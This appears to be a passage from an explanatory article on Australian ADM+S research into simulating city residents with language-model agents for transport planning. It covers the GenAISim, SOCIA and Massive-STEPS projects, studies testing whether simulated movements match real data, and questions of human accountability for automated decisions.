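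This means a transport operator would need to check a model's fairness when it goes into service and again whenever travel patterns or the sensors change. Salim has warned that a model built before the pandemic may no longer work. That warning applies to fairness as well as accuracy, because people in one suburb may have changed their travel more than people in another.

Christopher Leckie of the University of Melbourne leads a related project on routing, and Salim is one of the investigators. Melbourne Law School's *Adaptive, Multi-Factor balanced, Regulatory Compliant Routing ADM Systems* describes an early plan to combine fairness, privacy and legal guarantees, mainly for transport. ADM+S now describes the project more broadly, as work on allocating resources when demand is uncertain, such as in a natural disaster. The project also considers how criminals might manipulate the system to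 their advantage.

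## Simulating city residents with language models, and who answers for the decision, 2024–2026

Testing a new taxi rule or scooter app on the public can harm people it doesn't work for. Salim co-leads GenAISim, a project that would let planners test their options on simulated people first. The choices of these simulated people, called generative agents, come from a large language model (the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT). The other leaders are Jeffrey Chan and Hao Xue from computer science, Daniel Angus from communication, Sarah Pink from anthropology and Kimberlee Weatherall from law.

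ADM+S lists four objectives for the project. The researchers want to generate synthetic data that imitates or extends what people do in different settings, and to test hypotheses about the real world without being misled by chance correlations. They also plan to study stakeholders whose aims, constraints and incentives conflict, and to find out what happens when a language model makes decisions in a person's place.

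The project's partners are Bendigo Hospital, Halmstad University in Sweden and the University of Amsterdam, and its collaborators are the Gradient Institute and the University of Illinois. None of them runs a transport network. The project also covers health and urban policy.

### Trying out a bus route

Suppose a council wants to move a bus route from a winding back street to the main road. Passengers travelling past the area would save six minutes, but people in a retirement village would have to walk 500 metres further to a stop.

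The team would start with ticket records, the timetable, a street map and census figures. Pink's ethnographers could add details missing from the ticket records, such as that some older passengers ride mainly to be around other people.

Software would then create simulated residents to match the census. One might be a 78-year-old woman with no car and a weekly clinic appointment. The language model would use her description and the new timetable to plan her day, and might have her walk, ask for a lift or cancel the appointment. A traffic model would simulate everyone's plans together, so that a crowded bus delayed all its passengers.

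Other agents would represent the bus operator, a residents' group and the council's finance office. Their debate over the route might produce a compromise, such as keeping the bus on the back street between 10 am and 3 pm.

The team would run each option many times, because a language model's answers vary. Out of 1,000 simulated residents, the main road might save 400 people six minutes each but lead 30 to give up a weekly trip. The compromise might save 300 people six minutes each and lead ten to give up a trip. The simulation can't determine how many minutes are worth one missed clinic visit, so the councillors would have to choose. They could also ask the team to simulate another option, making the simulation part of the decision process, which is what "simulation in the loop" means.

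ADM+S names the project's leaders but does not say how they divide the work. The example suggests what each field could contribute. Computer scientists would build the agents and test them against data. Anthropologists could check whether the agents' reasons resemble the ones people give. A communication scholar could study how the agents argue and how the council presents the results. A lawyer would ask what the council owes the people in the retirement village and who is accountable to them if the forecast is wrong.

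### What earlier simulators lacked

Yuncheng Hua, a UNSW research fellow on the project, reviewed three earlier systems in 2024 slides titled *Using Large Language Model Agents for Generative, Data-Driven Simulations in Urban Planning*. In SOTOPIA, agents hold complex conversations, but too few can take part for researchers to study a whole population. In a platform for participatory planning, a virtual community of stakeholders debates a proposal, but its residents don't travel. OpenCity moves up to 10,000 agents around six cities, including Sydney, but the agents don't talk to each other.

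For the bus route, OpenCity could show crowding at a stop and the planning platform could show the argument about where to put the stop, but neither could show both. GenAISim's designers want it to show the crowding and the argument together.

Adding conversation to a simulation introduces another source of error. Gao, Xu and Dao (2024) warned in *Simulating Multi-Stakeholder Decision-Making with Generative Agents in Urban Planning* that such systems can misrepresent people. A language model playing the residents' group could accept a compromise that the real residents would reject.

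Some evidence of this problem comes from South Korea. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) built agents from the records of participants in a 2017 deliberative poll, in which citizens answer a survey, discuss an issue and answer again. The agents did not reproduce the participants' first answers. They also gave less weight to arguments attributed to their peers, which is a serious fault in a simulation of people persuading one another.

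### What the project has produced

ADM+S lists no publications in its entry for GenAISim, but its news reports have linked the work of two researchers, Wilson Wongso and Hua, to the project. Salim supervises Wongso, a doctoral student. ADM+S's *Wilson Wongso completes USA research trip* (2025) describes two of his projects, GenUP and Massive-STEPS, and places the research within GenAISim.

*GenUP* (2024) predicts the next place a person will visit. A language model writes a profile of the person's routines and preferences in ordinary language, and a second step uses the profile to make the prediction. The user can edit the profile without retraining the model. For example, someone who stops commuting could delete the sentence about weekday trains, which would be impossible if the profile were a list of numbers. The paper reports more accurate predictions across several datasets.

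According to ADM+S (2026), Hua's tool, SOCIA, semi-automatically turns the requirements of a policy question into code for a simulator, and people help refine the result. In the version described in *Socia-∇* (2025), language-model agents write the code, run it, measure its errors and repair it, then repeat the cycle. The team tested it on three tasks: user modelling, face-mask adoption and personal mobility.

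A later version, *SOCIA-EVO* (Hua, Weatherhead and colleagues, 2026), separates changes to a simulator's structure from changes to its numerical settings, because errors in the two are easy to confuse. If a simulator predicts too few bus passengers, it may have the wrong figure for how far people will walk, or it may have left out school terms altogether, and adjusting the walking distance could hide that omission. The system also keeps a fixed blueprint, so that it does not drift away from the data's constraints over many rounds, and a record of which repairs have worked. Salim and Xue are co-authors.

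The Association for Computational Linguistics accepted the paper for its July 2026 meeting, and UNSW gave Hua a 12-month fellowship to develop the tool commercially. None of the GenAISim leaders from law, anthropology or communication co-wrote the SOCIA-EVO or Massive-STEPS papers, so the project's combination of disciplines is easier to see in its leadership than in these results.

### Massive-STEPS

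Researchers need records of real people to compare with simulated residents. *Massive-STEPS* (Wongso, Xue and Salim, 2026) brings together about 2.6 million check-ins from 15 cities, including Sydney and Melbourne. A check-in is a record of someone using an app to say they were at a point of interest (POI), such as a café or station. The paper acknowledges the centre and gives its grant number.

Much of the earlier research relied on check-ins from New York and Tokyo in 2012 and 2013. Wongso and colleagues used records from 2012–2013 and 2017–2018, and deliberately included less-studied cities such as Jakarta, Kuwait City and Petaling Jaya in Malaysia. They started with a collection from which other researchers had removed errors, such as journeys faster than sound. They kept check-ins inside each city's mapped boundary, then added the places' names, addresses and coordinates where available.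 They grouped each person's check-ins into trajectories, which are sequences with gaps of no more than eight hours between check-ins. They then dropped trajectories with only one check-in and people with fewer than three trajectories.

In the main test, a model is given a person's past locations and predicts where they will go next. The best of 11 models trained on the data ranked the right place first only 23.4% of the time, averaged over the cities, though that is far better than chance in a city with thousands of places.

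The researchers also gave the task to general language models without training them on the data. The best method matched or beat the trained models in several cities, including Jakarta and Moscow. However, it gave the language model a list of candidate places ordered by distance, which makes the task easier if the list includes the right answer.

Accuracy generally fell for the later period. The accuracy of Gemini 2.0 Flash, the best of the language models, dropped from 25.6% to 13.6% in Sydney but barely changed in Melbourne. Some of these comparisons are based on very few trips. In Tangerang, for example, every model scored exactly 0% or 50% for the later period.

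Models also did worse in cities with a more even mix of places. Wongso and colleagues measured this mix with entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of places in category i. Entropy is zero if every place is a restaurant and highest if the categories have equal shares. The rank correlation between entropy and model performance was −0.643. It is harder to predict where a person will go after work in a city with an even mix of gyms, bars and shops than in one with mostly restaurants. With only 15 cities, though, some other difference could explain the pattern.

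In another test, models had to tell whether a trajectory ended on a weekday or at the weekend. Logistic regression, a simple statistical method trained on the categories of the places visited, was right 65.8% of the time. The best language model scored 64.5%.

The dataset is a limited check on simulated residents. The average trajectory has only two or three check-ins, so it leaves out most of a day. The dataset covers no African cities. It also has no information on age, income or disability, so a planner could not use it to see whether simulated 78-year-olds behave like real ones. Some cities have very little data. Beijing has only 56 users, compared with 23,700 in Istanbul. The records also predate the pandemic.

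### Do simulated residents move like real people?

Santos, Viana and Silva (2026) argue in *When Plausible Is Not Realistic* that developers who simulate city residents with language models have mostly tested whether a simulated day looks believable, and seldom whether the movements match real ones. A resident who wakes at seven, goes to work and eats lunch at noon can seem believable even if her office is in the wrong suburb or she stays there too long.

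Other researchers have found the same weakness. In *LLMs for Human Mobility*, a review of the field, Gao and Wu (2026) criticise one simulator because no numerical test of its trajectories supports its realism. In *GTA*, Lämmer, Colley and Ebel (2026) compare their simulator with 13 earlier systems and studies that used language models, and mark at least 12 of them as not validated against real-world data.

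Santos and colleagues tested two simulators, AgentSociety and CitySim. They used the movements of 504 people in Greater Paris over seven days and 500 people in Shanghai over ten days. They ran each simulator three times with about the same number of agents. In Paris, they gave the agents the real people's homes, workplaces and demographic details.

They measured most errors with the Wasserstein distance, the average amount one would have to shift the values in one set to turn it into the other. If every simulated trip were 2 km too long, the distance would be 2 km. For Shanghai, they also compared the original 500 people with another 500 real people to see how much two samples differ by chance.

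| Difference from the real sample, measured by Santos and colleagues | AgentSociety, Paris | CitySim, Paris | AgentSociety, Shanghai | CitySim, Shanghai | Other real people, Shanghai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trip length (km) | 14.8 | 7.5 | 8.7 | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| Range of a person's movements (km) | 7.3 | 3.5 | 4.3 | 4.9 | 1.0 |
| Trip duration (minutes) | 24.4 | 24.3 | 9.3 | 19.3 | 0.3 |
| Time spent at a place (hours) | 4.0 | 30.2 | 4.8 | 36.4 | 0.3 |

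CitySim's trip lengths were more accurate, but its agents stayed in one place far too long. Its more elaborate instructions led agents to look for very specific destinations, such as a bird-watching site instead of a park, and the agents spent more time at home. The figure of 30.2 hours for Paris also varied greatly between runs.

Like people, the agents made many short trips and few long ones, and AgentSociety came close to the real mix of purposes, such as work and leisure. It was worse at reproducing the order in which people did things. In Paris, its agents tended to visit the right areas, but activity often peaked 3 to 12 hours too early or too late, so a planner could not use the results to decide when to run a bus.

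Santos and colleagues measured how closely the flows of people between areas matched, on a scale from 0 to 1. On a medium-sized grid in Shanghai, both simulators scored below 0.05, but the two groups of real people scored only 0.09. With 500 people spread over so many areas, even real samples hardly overlap, so the simulators' low scores are less damning than they look. The coarser grid gives better evidence of a fault in the simulators, because the real groups scored 0.30 there, while AgentSociety scored 0.14 and CitySim 0.05.

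Some of the faults have ordinary causes. AgentSociety could send a hungry agent to any place on the map, even a distant one that sold no food. More than 57% of the mapped places around Paris were objects such as benches, bicycle parking and waste baskets. Adding places from another source made the map agree much better with an official French inventory. Better maps and rules might remove part of the error, though CitySim still did badly after the researchers corrected how it chose destinations.

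Santos and colleagues rebuilt CitySim from its published description because its code is not public, so their version may differ from the original. They did not test any GenAISim tool. Cost also limited the size of the experiment. They estimated that simulating 500 agents for seven to ten days with a small commercial model would cost about $130–200 and take several days.

### What the simulators' developers can say in reply

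The SOCIA-EVO paper comes closest to a reply from Salim's project. Hua and colleagues report that their simulators are "statistically consistent with observational data", which is a stricter standard than a believable story. The council needs more than that. A simulator could match last month's bus trips but fail to predict what passengers will do when the route moves, because nobody has yet observed that change.

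*Joint Workflow and Prompt Optimization for User Behavior Simulation* (2026) describes SOCIA-∇ as its strongest competitor. This isn't an independent check, because the SOCIA-∇ results are taken from the SOCIA-∇ paper. The 2026 paper also links to a code repository belonging to Salim's research group.

Researchers elsewhere have based agents more closely on real populations. Lämmer and colleagues gave their agents characteristics from a German mobility survey and simulated their travel in a detailed traffic model of Berlin. The agents reproduced some real patterns, including how choice of transport varies with social and economic status, but showed systematic errors in trip length and transport preferences.

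In *CityReal*, Bougie, Ye and Watanabe (2026) went further by correcting their agents against population statistics. Two of the three had created CitySim, and all work at Woven by Toyota. In CityReal, a language model looks for gaps between the simulation and the real figures, then suggests changes to the instructions for a group of agents. If simulated retirees travelled too early, for example, it might add a tendency to leave home later. The software then builds on the changes that reduce the overall gap.

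With 3,000 agents in Tokyo, CityReal closely matched a national survey of how people of different ages spend their time, as well as the hourly pattern of trips. Some of this match is expected because the method adjusts agents to fit real statistics. The researchers also compared its map of crowds in the Shibuya district with smartphone data, which is more persuasive evidence if they did not also use those data for the adjustment. They used another language model, GPT-5, to judge whether the agents' days seemed human, so that test again measured plausibility. When they used agents to predict people's well-being, a standard machine-learning model trained on real data did slightly better than the agents.

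Salim's group may also combine language models with older theory. After the 2025 conference, Wongso visited Marta González at Berkeley. Some of the patterns Santos and colleagues tested come from González's research on phone records. Wongso told ADM+S that researchers with a background in language models can overlook classical theories of movement, and hoped to build "hybrid" systems that use both.

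### A person who only signs off

Even an accurate simulator would not settle who answers for the decision. Jake Goldenfein, a legal scholar at the University of Melbourne, leads a project on that question, with Salim and Weatherall as investigators. Goldenfein is also a researcher on GenAISim, so Salim works with lawyers on both projects. Two of GenAISim's three research fellows are at Weatherall's university.

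ADM+S's *Humans, Machines, and Decision Responsibility* questions two safeguards that regulators often require: a human in the loop and an explanation of the decision. The human sometimes acts as a "rubber stamp", which separates accountability from the people and processes that determined the result. Explanations may be of little use to the person affected or the decision-maker, and may distract them from asking why an organisation makes such decisions. ADM+S says empirical research supports these doubts, but its summary names no studies.

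Suppose a council officer has an hour to review the bus simulation. She sees a ranking, a map and some remarks by simulated residents, and approves the top option. She cannot know that the software treated benches as destinations. When passengers complain, the council can cite her approval, although whoever chose the map introduced the mistake.

An explanation could make her more confident but no better informed. If she asked why a simulated passenger had given up the bus, the language model would produce a fluent answer, perhaps that the hill was too steep. The hill may be too steep for many people, but no resident had said so. Discussing the hill could also keep the council from asking why it had considered only two routes.

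Removing the officer would not correct the map, however, and would leave the residents with nobody to hold to account. A post on the Blog of the APA, *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (2023), quotes a slide from a 1979 IBM presentation that says "a computer can never be held accountable". The Lamarr Institute's *That wasn't me!* describes philosophers' worry about a responsibility gap. An applicant can blame a recruiter who discriminates, or take legal action, but some philosophers argue that there may be nobody to blame when a fully automated system does the same.

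Explanations are worth keeping for a similar reason. A resident who learns that the forecast assumed everyone could walk 500 metres can challenge that assumption. Salim's Transparent Machines project was looking for usable explanations of this kind. Researchers on Goldenfein's project want to find out what people can usefully do inside automated systems and what explanations they need. They don't propose abolishing either safeguard. In the bus example, the officer would need enough time, evidence from outside the simulation and the authority to reject every option.

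These questions apply to GenAISim's plan to study a language model that substitutes for a decision-maker, which could mean two things. The model might simulate a councillor to show how the council could respond to a protest. A mistake there would produce a bad forecast, which the real councillors could still reject. Or the model might choose the actual route, in which case a mistake would affect passengers. The council would still be responsible, since it would have chosen to delegate the decision, but no councillor would have weighed the missed clinic visits against the six minutes saved.

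The stage at which people take part also matters. SOCIA-∇ involves them only to confirm the task at the start, to save experts' time. ADM+S describes SOCIA more broadly, as a system in which people help with refinement. An official who only confirmed the task could ask for a simulation of travel times and never learn that it had left out passengers who use wheelchairs.
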